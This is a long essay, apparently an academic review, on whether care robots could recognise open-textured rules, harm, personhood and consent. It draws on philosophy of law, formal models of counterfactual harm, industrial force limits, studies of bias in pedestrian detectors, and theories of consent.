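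Schauer also distinguishes two ways a rule can fail. The philosopher J. L. Austin imagined a goldfinch that met every criterion for being a goldfinch and then exploded. If a law protected goldfinches, nobody would know whether it covered this one, because the meaning of "goldfinch" doesn't settle the case. Samuel Pufendorf, writing in the seventeenth century, considered a surgeon who performs an emergency operation where the law forbids drawing blood in the streets. The law's words clearly apply to the surgeon, but applying them gives a terrible result. Schauer suggests calling this second problem legal rather than linguistic open texture.

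A care robot that must not take hold of a person without her consent can face both kinds of case. The example of the woman who leaned on its stiffened forearm was a linguistic case. If a resident faints and the robot catches her, it has clearly taken hold of her without her consent, but hardly anyone would want it to let her fall.

Hart thought that legal rules always have exceptions nobody can list in advance. Schauer disagrees, because a legal system can tolerate some bad results in order to stop judges, officials and police officers from changing a rule whenever they think, perhaps wrongly, that they know better. Hart later accepted that a legal system could use purpose or intention, instead of wording, to separate the core from the penumbra. How literally to apply a rule is therefore partly a choice about how far to trust whoever applies it. Robot builders have a good argument for literal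 rules, because a robot may be very bad at working out purposes. But literal rules will produce bad results in every case like the fainting resident that the builders fail to foresee.

### When the wording and the purpose conflict

Hart and Fuller also made claims about how people use rules that can be tested. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, 2020) reports four studies. In the first, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant owner who banned dogs because one had been a nuisance to customers. Each volunteer then judged four of eight possible violations. Almost everyone (98%) thought that a badly behaved dog in a pig costume broke the rule, and 90% thought the same of a quiet dog that could pass for a toy. Only 7% thought a goldfish broke it. Opinion on a guide dog was almost evenly divided, with 48% judging that it broke the rule.

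In the second study, 200 volunteers considered four rules about shoes in a house, vehicles in a park, sleeping at a station and phones in class. The researchers varied whether each act broke the rule's wording, its purpose, both or neither. The table uses the rule "no shoes allowed in the house", whose purpose is to keep the floor clean, as an example, but the percentages are for all four rules combined.

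| Example | Breaks the wording? | Breaks the purpose? | Judged a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty boots | Yes | Yes | 93% |
| Brand-new shoes | Yes | No | 62% |
| Bare, muddy feet | No | Yes | 22% |
| Bare, clean feet | No | No | 4% |

People gave more weight to the wording than to the purpose, as Hart's view would predict. But they did not ignore the purpose, and a robot that applied only the wording would have disagreed with more than a third of them about the new shoes. The park rule was an exception. The researchers had used a toy car as their example of a harmless vehicle, and most people apparently didn't think it was a vehicle.

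The preference for wording looks less stable in the fourth study. Its 364 participants saw only cases in which wording and purpose conflicted, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that someone had broken the rule. Some also had to judge whether the person was morally blameworthy. Among those not asked about blame, acts that broke only the wording and acts that broke only the purpose scored almost the same on average, at 3.46 and 3.54. Among those who were asked, the averages were 4.58 for wording and 3.45 for purpose. Struchiner and colleagues suggest that people who can express their moral opinion separately keep it out of their answer about the rule.

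This complicates training a classifier on human judgements. A company might show people recordings of a robot and ask whether it broke a rule. Adding a question about blame to the same form could change their answers, and the company would treat whichever answers it collected as the correct labels.

Later studies confirm that both considerations matter. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, 2022) reports experiments with 5,794 participants, including a survey in 15 countries. People mostly relied on a rule's letter over its spirit, and legal experts did so more than laypeople, but the strength of this tendency varied greatly between countries. In a two-player game, people kept closer to the literal meaning when they had an incentive to match each other's answers but could not communicate. This is probably because people who disagree about morality can still predict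 how others will read a word. Strangers who share a corridor with a robot might also value that predictability.

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, gave 115 people either published examples or newly written ones. Wording and purpose influenced people's judgements of both sets, but wording had slightly less influence on the new examples. Wording and purpose also influenced the language models' responses.

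Dong and colleagues have a way to turn disagreement into a score. They ask a group of people whether a rule permits or prohibits a particular case, and average the answers to get a number *x* between 0 and 1. The case then scores

4*x*(1 − *x*)

Each case scores 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if opinion is evenly split. A rule's score is the average over all its cases. For the restaurant rule, the yes-or-no answers give almost 1 for the guide dog and 0.26 for the goldfish. A robot's builders could use such scores to compare two drafts of a rule before installing either. But the scores depend on which cases someone thought to include, so they cannot measure the trouble unforeseen cases will cause.

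### Law as a computer program

Programmers who turn law into code have dealt with open texture for decades. In 1988, Trevor Bench-Capon and Marek Sergot proposed representing an open-textured term by rules that can conflict. Such a program might produce one argument that a scooter is a vehicle because it has a motor and another that it isn't because children play with it, then leave the user to decide. This works well for a lawyer at a desk, but a robot that has already started to close its gripper needs an answer, and usually nobody is there to read the arguments.

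Henry Prakken examined in 2017 how autonomous vehicles could be made to conform to Dutch traffic law. The difficulties he identified included exceptions, conflicts between rules, open texture, vagueness and the need for common sense. For example, Dutch law forbids drivers to endanger or obstruct other traffic, and no list of manoeuvres covers everything that might do so. Clement Guitton and colleagues later suggested measuring open texture before encoding a law. In *The challenge of open-texture in law* (2024), they had people mark the open-textured words in legal text and found that pairs of annotators largely agreed. Programmers can use such annotations to identify which words will cause trouble, but the annotations don't define those words.

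Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, wrote the UK Highway Code's rules about junctions in Logical English, a restricted form of English that converts into the programming language Prolog, and tested them on simulated cars. One rule requires a driver at a stop sign to wait for "a safe gap in the traffic". Sartor and colleagues assume that the vehicle's sensor readings are correct. But even if a sensor correctly measures the gap in metres, whether the gap is safe also depends on the speed of the traffic, the state of the road and how much risk is acceptable. The system leaves room for later judgement, because monitoring programs record possible violations and a separate component then checks whether an exception applies.

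Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose a system that promises different things for different parts of the law. A language model translates legal text into a formal language, and a separate program checks the result. The formal language extends Catala, a programming language that represents a legal rule as a default with exceptions:

(e₁, …, eₙ | j := c)

In Catala, a rule gives result c if condition j holds, unless one of the exceptions e₁ to eₙ applies. If exactly one exception applies, the program returns the result of that exception. If two or more apply, it reports a conflict. If no exception applies and j is false, it reports that the rule gives no answer. These reports are useful because they identify some of the places where a person has to decide. Catala has helped uncover an error in the software that calculates French family benefits.

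For a question such as when a filing is due, Heydari and Leowald's checker can prove that the answer follows from the formalised rules. For an open-textured question, it can show only that the argument covers every required step and that the steps connect properly, so people can still disagree about the premises. A robot with such a checker could prove that it had considered whether a resident consented before lifting her, but not that she had consented.

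Heydari and Leowald think the uncertain area may shrink as decisions accumulate, drawing on the philosopher John Horty's account of precedent. Suppose a court applying a ban on vehicles has ruled that a moped counts as one because it is motorised and fast enough to endanger pedestrians, and that these reasons outweigh its recreational use. The court must then also exclude a motorised scooter with the same features. It must let in a child's tricycle, because there is no reason to exclude it. But the earlier decision does not settle whether to let in an ambulance, because nobody has yet weighed danger to pedestrians against an emergency.

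A care home could build up precedents for its robot in this way, and they would probably settle many everyday cases. But the robot would still have to recognise the features on which each decision rested. "Fast enough to endanger pedestrians" is easier to detect than "vehicle that the rule ought to exclude", but it still requires a judgement about danger. A new case can also always involve a reason that nobody has weighed, so precedents can reduce the range of uncertain cases but never eliminate it.

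In *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*, Sileno (2024) argues that engineers can trace the meaning of an instruction inside a computer back to operations built into the hardware. Once a program refers to anything outside the computer, however, people have to specify what its terms cover, and they can never be sure that they have formalised them correctly. Sileno therefore wants systems designed on the assumption that mistakes will happen, so that people can appeal against decisions or overrule them. An appeal can change how a robot treats the next resident, but it comes too late for a resident the robot has already lifted against her will.

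### Do moral terms have a pattern at all?

Everything so far applies to "vehicle" and "gold" as well as to moral terms, but some philosophers think moral terms have a further problem. A term with open texture can still have many clear cases, which a programmer could try to describe. John McDowell, in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), suggested that even the clear cases of a moral term may have nothing in common that can be described without using moral terms. Philosophers call such terms "shapeless".

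The word "cruel" can apply to kicking a dog, to a joke about a child's weight, and to saying nothing when a friend badly needs an answer. A nurse who causes far more pain by cleaning a burn is not being cruel. The cruel acts have very little in common in terms of movement, sound and force, and some resemble kind acts more than they resemble each other.

McDowell argued against the idea that a moral concept consists of a neutral description plus an attitude, such as disapproval. If it did, an outsider who did not share the attitude could learn the neutral part and correctly predict which new acts people would call cruel. McDowell saw no reason to think this would always be possible. To see why the acts belong together, the outsider might have to understand what concerns people about cruelty. McDowell accepted supervenience, the principle that two situations cannot differ morally unless they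 also differ in some other way. But it doesn't follow that all cruel situations share a pattern that anyone could recognise without the concept of cruelty.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that people learn a moral term from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases with a fair amount of agreement. They could not do this if the examples had nothing in common, just as nobody could learn to continue a list of randomly chosen numbers. Since moral differences always come with non-moral ones, Jackson, Pettit and Smith concluded that there must be a pattern in the non-moral facts, though it may be too complicated for anyone to state.

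McDowell's defenders can answer that learners pick up the moral pattern itself. "Funny" may work similarly. People often agree on whether a new joke is funny, although nobody can describe what all funny things have in common without mentioning that people find them funny. Jackson, Pettit and Smith's side can respond that human reactions are also facts about the world, which somebody could in principle describe in non-moral terms. This response is reasonable, but it makes the pattern less useful to an engineer, who may have to model human reactions as well as the scene in front of the robot.

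If McDowell is right, a classifier trained on images and force readings could label every training example of cruelty correctly and still have no reliable basis for judging the next case. A large enough network can fit almost any finite list of examples, including one with no pattern. Good test results would not rule this out if the test cases closely resembled the training examples. The machine would need some grasp of the concerns behind the word, and more examples might not provide it.

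If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, a classifier has a pattern to learn even though nobody can write it down, which favours learning from examples over hand-written definitions. But their argument establishes only that the pattern exists in the non-moral facts as a whole. These include promises, intentions and past events, and a camera records very few of them. The argument also doesn't establish how many examples a machine would need. Children learning the word "cruel" get years of correction from people who explain what was wrong with a particular remark, while a classifier usually gets only the remark and a label, so many more wrong patterns fit its training data.

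## What would a robot have to detect to recognise harm?

Cameras can detect bruises and falls, but whether a robot has harmed someone can also depend on what would have happened otherwise, which no sensor can record. A robot might bruise a resident's arm by grabbing her for no reason or by catching her as she falls downstairs, and the two bruises could look identical. Most people would say that the catch did her no harm, because without it she would probably have broken a hip.

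### Conditions to leave alone

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, tried to manage without a full definition of harm. They worried about a software agent that frees up disk space by deleting irreplaceable files, and about a robot that fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller in the middle of a busy highway. They gave a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions to reach a goal, two new kinds of instruction:

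- dont-disturb(C): never make condition C false
- restore(C): if C becomes false along the way, make it true again by the end

In symbols, a plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every step *j*,

W₀ ⊨ C implies Wⱼ ⊨ C

where W₀ describes the world at the start, Wⱼ describes it after step *j*, and ⊨ means that the condition holds in that description. The agent only has to avoid new violations, so it need not protect a file that was already exposed when it started. A dont-disturb condition overrides the user's orders, and the user's orders override a restore condition.

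Before the planner adds an action, it checks each of the action's effects against every dont-disturb condition. Suppose it must never delete a file that has no backup on tape, and the action would delete one. The planner can add a step to back up the file first, or it can drop the deletion and look for another way to free up space. If an action does damage only in certain circumstances, the planner can also prevent those circumstances.

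The planner does all this without any concept of harm, because the programmer has already specified every condition worth protecting in terms the machine can check. This is manageable on a computer, where the system can look up whether a file has a backup. In a nursing home, a programmer could write dont-disturb(comfortable(resident)), but would still have to work out how the robot could tell whether the resident was comfortable.

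Weld and Etzioni also assumed that the agent has complete and correct information and that only the agent changes the world. Under the second assumption, the world would have stayed in its starting state if the agent had done nothing, so comparing the world before and after an action gives the same answer as comparing the world with and without it. The two comparisons can differ when someone is ill, because an illness can get worse without the agent doing anything. A patient can be worse off after taking a medicine than she was before, yet far better off than she would have been without it.

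They also had no good way to handle the rest of Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot from letting a person come to harm through inaction. They feared that an agent with incomplete information might refuse useful work and spend all its time checking for dangers it could prevent.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

According to the counterfactual comparative account, which many philosophers accept, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, if nobody had performed it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned this into a formula in *Counterfactual harm*. They introduce it with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%.

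The table shows what would happen to 100 patients on each treatment.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | 80 | 80 |
| Die | 20 | 20 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 10 |

The recovery rates are the same, but Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically prefer treatment 1, because it never kills anybody who would otherwise have lived. In a simplified form, their measure of harm is

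h = Σ P(y\* | a, y) · max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

*a* is the action taken and *y* is its outcome. The sum runs over each outcome y\* that might have followed a default action (in this example, no treatment). P is the probability of y\*, given what actually happened, and U is how good an outcome is for the person. The "max" means only outcomes better than the real one count, so one patient's gain cannot cancel another's loss. If recovery is worth 1 and death 0, the average harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

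The corresponding average benefits are 0.3 and 0.4. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both treatments, so a machine that maximises the recovery rate does not favour either. Richens and colleagues suggest subtracting the harm, multiplied by a chosen weight, from the score the machine maximises. In their model of dosing for the antipsychotic aripiprazole, a slightly lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.

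However, a robot could not work out the figure of 0.1 by watching every patient. It would see who took treatment 2 and died, but not which of them would have lived without it. The figure depends on the assumption that treatment 2 is equally likely to kill patients whether or not they would have recovered untreated. The harm would be 0 if the treatment killed only people who would have died anyway, and 0.2 if it killed only people who would have recovered. In all three cases, 80% of people in a clinical trial would recover with the treatment and 50% without it.

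Richens and colleagues prove that having people penalise harmful outcomes during training cannot solve this problem in general. For any score that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome, under mild conditions, there is some change in the environment after which the policy with the highest score does needless harm, even if the machine retrains in the changed environment. The theorem does not show how often a real robot would encounter such a change.

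### Causes and defaults

The simple comparison gives the wrong answer in cases of pre-emption, where one cause acts just before another would have had the same effect. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. He would have died anyway, so the simple comparison implies that the heart attack did not harm him. Bradley thought the notion of harm was so confused that philosophers should replace it.

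Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, reply that many of these puzzles are really about causation, and that existing causal models can handle them. On their definition, an action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- the outcome is worse for her than a default level of welfare
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one

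To test whether an event caused an outcome, they imagine that the event did not happen but keep some other facts as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If they keep that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death and harmed him.

The default also distinguishes harming someone from failing to benefit them. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them, Robin is worse off than he might have been, but hardly anyone would say that Batman harmed him. Robin had no reason to expect the clubs, so the default is that he has none. Beckers and colleagues treat a waiter's missing tip differently in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, and in European countries where nobody expects one. A care robot could stay on its charger while a resident struggles to stand. If the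 home has promised her the robot's help, the robot has arguably harmed her, but if it is only there to deliver laundry, it has failed to benefit her, even though the two cases could look identical on video.

Richens and colleagues also use a default, but theirs is an action rather than a level of welfare. They handle pre-emption by measuring harm along chosen causal paths. If Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have, they ignore the theft's effect on Eve. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeller choose the paths that give the desired answer.

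In return, Richens and colleagues argue that the rival definition finds harm where there is none. They imagine a drowning soldier whose officer decides not to try to rescue him. An enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. But the rival definition lets us hold fixed that the second sharpshooter did not fire, and on that assumption the soldier would have survived a rescue attempt. The definition therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier, although nothing the officer could do would have saved him.

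The two groups even disagree about whether treatment 1 does harm. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) extends Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's definition to amounts of harm. Under that version, treatment 1 does some harm, because some of the patients it fails to save would have lived on treatment 2. Richens and colleagues reply that people usually judge a medicine's harms against no treatment rather than against the best treatment for each patient.

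People who accept the same definition of harm can still disagree about which alternatives to include. Beckers and colleagues describe an autonomous car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. Its rules allow the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, so it does not alert him. It steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob, but much less severely than doing nothing would have. If these were the only two options, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, since the alternative was worse. Bob says he would have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If the model includes that option, and Bob is right about his driving, the car did strictly harm him. A perfect recording of the crash would not settle the disagreement, because Bob never had the chance to swerve.

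### What sensors can supply

To apply either definition, a robot would need a causal model, a measure of welfare and a default. Its sensors can help with the causal model, because the robot can act and check the results against the model's predictions. But to judge harm, it must also estimate what a different action would have caused in the same circumstances. This is feasible for simple mechanics, such as using a simulator to show that a cup would have stayed on the table if the robot's elbow hadn't knocked it off. It is much harder for bodies and minds, since a camera can record a resident's fall but not how brittle her bones are or whether she was about to faint anyway.

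Sensors give only partial evidence about welfare. A camera can detect a grimace and a microphone can detect a cry, both signs of pain at that moment, but neither shows how much a resident would mind missing her walk in the garden. Someone also has to decide whose view of her welfare counts. Beckers and colleagues mention a parent who refuses a child ice cream, where one might use the parent's view of what is good for the child.

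A robot cannot sense the default, because it depends on institutional facts such as promises, duties and customs. The robot must get it from a person or a record. Sometimes people will not agree on a default, and then "harm" is undefined. For example, Beckers and colleagues suggest that people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a suffering patient by euthanising her may be disagreeing about the right default.

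### Dangerous to whom?

A robot that cannot compute harm exactly might still recognise danger. Hutler and colleagues propose a "harm ontology", a systematic catalogue of the ways people can come to harm. When they wrote, one of them was developing it as a knowledge graph, which represents things as points and their relationships as links. Computer vision identifies the objects in a scene and their attributes, such as a sharp edge or a hot surface, as well as the people present and their vulnerabilities. The robot infers a danger when the graph links an object's attribute to a vulnerability of someone who might be exposed to it.

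On this approach, whether an object is dangerous depends on the person exposed to it. A peanut biscuit is harmless to most residents but could kill one who has an allergy. This improves on a fixed list of dangerous objects, and researchers now test models trained on images and language for a similar ability to spot physical danger. But the method works only if the robot has information about the person's vulnerability. It can detect a walking frame with a camera, but it would need the resident's medical record to identify an allergy.

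The planned catalogue also covers financial, emotional, reputational and cultural harms, and injuries to dignity. These will probably be much harder to infer from a picture. The graph could link a hot kettle to burnt skin with some confidence, but whether a joke humiliates someone depends on who is listening and what happened earlier.

Hutler and colleagues' example of a surgical robot shows that a robot has to interpret even a physical injury to recognise harm. The robot has to cut the patient open to reach an organ. It must treat this incision as acceptable, but not an accidental nick to an artery. Hutler and colleagues describe the planned incision both as an acceptable harm and as not a harm at all.

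The comparative definitions account for both descriptions. The cut is a local injury, but a patient who needs the operation is better off, on balance, than she would have been without it. The nicked artery leaves her worse off than a competent operation would have. The robot therefore has to compare each cut with a different default, even though a force sensor on the scalpel might register both in much the same way.

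The robot also has to know which events it is responsible for. Hutler and colleagues say that if a surgical robot leaves a sponge inside a patient, it has caused the infection that follows, not merely allowed it, because removing the sponge was part of its task. The robot could not tell from the sponge alone who was supposed to remove it.

### Force and pressure limits

Factory safety standards use proxies for harm that can be measured now. Collaborative robots work beside people without a fence, and the standards limit how hard they may press or strike a human body. According to *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by the machine-safety consultancy IBF Solutions, pressure limits matter most for sharp edges and force limits for broad contact, such as a bump from a robot's arm. In reduced-speed operation, the robot may move no faster than 250 millimetres per second.

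The limits cover 29 regions of the body and were first published in 2016. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of the main standard, ISO 10218-2, keeps the same values. The standard now also requires installers to measure the forces and pressures of possible contacts.

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the force limits partly to a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when each person began to feel pain. The allowed force for an impact lasting less than half a second is at least twice the limit for sustained pressure. Pain usually begins before injury, so the limits are cautious for people like those in the study.

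To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers treat the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents soft tissue. The highest safe speed at impact is

v = F / √(kμ), where μ = m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

F is the force limit, *k* is the stiffness of the tissue, and m₁ and m₂ are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. The standards give a forearm an effective mass of 2 kilograms, so for a robot arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms, μ is about 1.7 kilograms. A forearm trapped against a table cannot move away, so Zanella and colleagues recommend treating its mass as infinite, which makes μ equal to 10 kilograms. The lower force limit for sustained pressure also applies. Together, these changes reduce the safe speed to about a fifth of the speed for a forearm that is free to move.

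Even this proxy depends on perception. The robot can safely use the higher speed only if it can tell that it might hit a forearm and not a face, and that the forearm is free to move. Zanella and colleagues say that most industrial installations have no such system, partly because the technology is not yet reliable enough.

A nursing home cannot simply adopt the factory limits. The standard excludes healthcare, lifting people and places open to the public (ISO, 2025). A frail resident may also be injured by a force that a healthy adult would barely notice. The limits may change, since the German standards institute DIN lists a new document on them, begun in June 2025, on its project page *Collaborative Safety*.

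Better force limits would still miss many harms. A robot could stay within them and still knock away a resident's cane without touching her, nudge her gently at the top of a staircase, fail to bring her medicine, humiliate her in front of visitors or lift her carefully against her will. It might also log a violation when it grips her hard enough to stop her from falling downstairs.

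## What would it have to detect to recognise a person and their consent?

To follow the rule against taking hold of a person without consent, a care robot has to detect that a resident is a person and that she has agreed.

Developers train a person detector to recognise human figures, using images in which people have drawn boxes around them. But the rule protects anyone to whom people owe certain duties. A mannequin has a human shape, but nobody owes it anything. Staff owe a resident asleep under a duvet the same care as anyone else, though the camera may show little but bedding. People also disagree about whether some patients are still persons, such as one whose brain has died but whose heart is still beating, and a sharper image would not settle the question. Such disputes are rare in a nursing home, so a human shape is a good proxy for "person" there, provided the detector finds everyone's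 shape about equally well.

### Whom detectors miss

Most of the evidence on this comes from street scenes. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors, four general-purpose and four built for pedestrians, on 8,311 images from four driving datasets. Two annotators labelled each clearly visible pedestrian as male or female and as a child or an adult. One dataset, collected in the United States, already had labels for skin tone. The table gives the study's miss rates, averaged over the eight detectors. The miss rate is the share of labelled pedestrians that a detector fails to find.

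| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Male | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Female | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults. This may be because children are smaller and so take up fewer pixels. The difference in miss rate between male and female pedestrians was negligible by day, but at night six of the detectors missed female pedestrians significantly more often than male ones.

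An overall accuracy figure can hide how much more often a detector misses children than adults. Cascade RCNN, one of the best detectors, missed 5.1% of adults and 26.6% of children. Only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children, so its overall miss rate is less than 6%.

The result for skin tone changed between versions of the study. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*, a press release about an earlier version, reported detection accuracy just over 7.5% higher for light-skinned pedestrians. The final version found an average difference of under half a percentage point, slightly favouring people with darker skin. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) likewise reports no significant bias by perceived gender, ethnicity or skin tone in a newer detector, YOLO11, on two other datasets.

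Posture also affects whether a detector finds someone. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. The detectors were worse at finding people who stood with their legs together, kept their arms straight or were side-on to the camera, as people crossing the road usually are. Hiding someone's lower body reduced detection more than hiding the head. Detectors may therefore miss residents of nursing homes, many of whom sit behind tables or with blankets over their legs, although nobody in this study was photographed in a nursing home.

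The miss rate also depends on how confident the detector must be before its output counts. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues raised the required confidence from 0 to 0.75, the miss rate of the best detector rose from 1.2% to 10.8%, and that of another, ALFNet, rose from 7.2% to 60.6%. With a low threshold, the robot will mistake more coats and cushions for people. Misclassified pedestrians have died on the road, and whoever sets this threshold is making a moral choice, as with the ethical governor's threshold.

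### The Solarian accent

In Asimov's novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), the people of the planet Solaria have told their robots that only those who speak with a Solarian accent are human. The robots still obey the First Law, but they will attack visitors from other planets.

The Solarians left the wording of the law unchanged. Similarly, a programmer could define the care robot's *p*, the statement that a person is within reach, so that only people with a certain accent count as persons. The robot would still comply by belief, so an inspector who read only the rule and the log would find nothing wrong.

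The definition of "person" can also be narrowed unintentionally. A detector that misses a quarter of children excludes them in effect, though less predictably than the Solarian definition excluded foreigners. An inspector could expose the Solarian definition by sending in one foreign visitor, but finding the gap in the detector took thousands of images and someone to label the children in them.

### A state of mind or a signal?

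Consent releases someone from a duty, so lifting a resident who has consented does not wrong her in the way it otherwise would. Philosophers disagree about what she has to do to give consent. Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, calls the two main positions the Mental View and the Behavioral View.

On the Mental View, consent happens entirely in the mind. Heidi Hurd argued in 1996 that people consent to an act by intending it to take place. Larry Alexander argued the same year that they consent by intending to give up their complaint about it. A resident who would rather stay in her chair, but decides not to object to being moved, seems to consent on Alexander's account but perhaps not on Hurd's. The Behavioral View, which Dougherty defends, also requires her to do something others could observe, and to communicate her consent if the stakes are high.

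Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, accept that a promise has to be communicated but deny that consent does. They also object that Dougherty's view would treat a man whose partner wants sex but has not communicated it as being as culpable as a man whose partner does not want it at all. Dougherty replies that both men can act wrongly without acting equally wrongly, and that the law could define two offences with different penalties.

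In *Defective Normative Powers*, Renzo (2022) argues that both sides focus too much on the person who consents. Renzo imagines a father who sees on a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from his car. The father cannot contact his son, but he silently consents so that his son will not become a thief. Renzo calls this consent "defective" because full consent also requires the person who receives it to be sensitive to the other's state of mind. Without that sensitivity, the receiver may still owe an apology or an explanation.

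Suppose a care robot lifts a resident at ten o'clock because that is the scheduled time. She happens to want to get up but gives no sign of it. She consents on the Mental View, does not consent on Dougherty's view, and gives only defective consent on Renzo's. A recording of a resident who silently objects could look the same. People who label such recordings to train a classifier will therefore have to choose a theory of consent, probably without realising it.

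The robot's builders can avoid part of this dispute by making the robot wait for a clear signal of consent. The Behavioral View requires one, and on the Mental View it is usually the best evidence available. But the builders would still need to settle the dispute to count the robot's mistakes.

American law offers a partial solution. *When Exceptions Are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) describes several kinds of consent from tort law, which covers private wrongs such as unwanted touching. *Actual* consent is a person's own willingness. *Apparent* consent exists when she is not willing but the other person reasonably believes she is, as when someone who hates being touched gets an unexpected handshake after a business meeting. *Presumed* consent applies when someone knows she has not agreed but reasonably believes she would if asked, and it could justify catching a resident who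 faints.

A rule based on apparent consent would be easier to check, because an investigator could examine the robot's evidence rather than the resident's mind. But someone would still have to judge whether the robot's belief was reasonable. The belief probably wasn't reasonable if the robot mistook a clearly spoken "no" for "go on". Sarathy and colleagues note that an act excused by apparent consent remains morally wrong.

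### What the robot could check before a lift

A care home resident can say "yes" and mean it without giving valid consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, valid consent in medicine must be informed, voluntary and given by someone with the capacity to decide. A care robot could get evidence for each condition from its sensors, the home's records or the resident's answers to questions.

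Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, argue that to consent, a person has to understand only three things: that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to consent to. The robot's microphone can help it check that its explanation was audible over the television, and the home's records can show which language she speaks and whether the robot has lifted her before, but neither shows that she understood this time. Asking her a question works better, especially one she cannot answer with "yes". If the robot plans to lift her and asks her what it is about to do, and she says "bring the tea", it should explain again.

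A resident may also misunderstand the robot itself. Berzuk (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, points out that robots that smile or hesitate can trigger people's social instincts, so people treat them as if their apparent inner life were real. She might agree to be lifted because she assumes the robot will notice if it hurts her. If it can't detect pain, someone needs to tell her.

To recognise consent, a robot would have to detect whether it was given voluntarily. A camera can show that a resident's son is standing over her, and a microphone can pick up his tone of voice. But the pressure may have come earlier, for example from a carer who complained that she was being difficult. Records might show, for example, that she agrees only when a particular carer is on duty. The robot could also speak to her alone and offer a real alternative, such as waiting for a nurse. Even then, she may not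 answer honestly if she is afraid of the consequences.

A care robot can influence whether a resident agrees to its request. BBC Science Focus' *Future counsellor robots could comfort humans with a simple pat* describes a small study by Laura Hoffmann and Nicole Krämer in which a humanoid robot tapped students on the hand during a conversation. The tap made them more likely to do what the robot asked. This is far from coercion, but a care robot probably shouldn't pat a resident's hand just before asking to lift her. Unlike most forms of pressure, a pat would appear in the robot's own record of its movements.

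**Competence.** In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 tests whether a person can make a particular decision at a particular time. She lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain leaves her unable to do any one of the following:

- understand the relevant information
- retain it
- use or weigh it in making the decision
- communicate the decision by any means

Nobody may conclude that she lacks capacity merely from her age or appearance, or from a condition that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions. A classifier that estimated capacity from her face would rely on this kind of evidence. A dementia diagnosis in her records is not enough, and an assessment from last month may no longer apply. The robot could test whether she understands and can weigh the options by asking what would happen if she stayed in the chair. It could test whether she has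 retained the information by repeating a question a minute later, though the Act accepts that retaining it for a short time can be enough. Its sensors matter most for communication, because it has to recognise a sign or a blink as well as speech.

If she lacks capacity, the Act protects a carer who acts without her consent, provided the carer has taken reasonable steps to check her capacity and reasonably believes both that she lacks it and that the action is in her best interests. If she resists and the carer uses force, the force must also be necessary to prevent harm to her and proportionate to that harm. The Act applies these tests to "a person", so presumably a member of staff, not the robot, would have to make the judgement.

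A refusal does not have to meet the same conditions as consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "no" to an intervention in one's body often counts even from someone who lacks the information or capacity to give a valid "yes". The robot should therefore stop when a resident says "no" or pulls her arm away, without first assessing whether she is competent to refuse. Those signals are also much easier to detect than understanding or freedom from pressure.

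### When a gesture counts as consent

Sarathy and colleagues describe a guest arriving at an expensive restaurant. The maître d' steps closer and says "May I?", the guest extends his arms, and the maître d' takes off his coat. Neither has mentioned a coat, but both understand what the guest has agreed to. The guest would have been outraged if the maître d' had patted him down, although at an airport the same gesture could have meant he agreed to a search.

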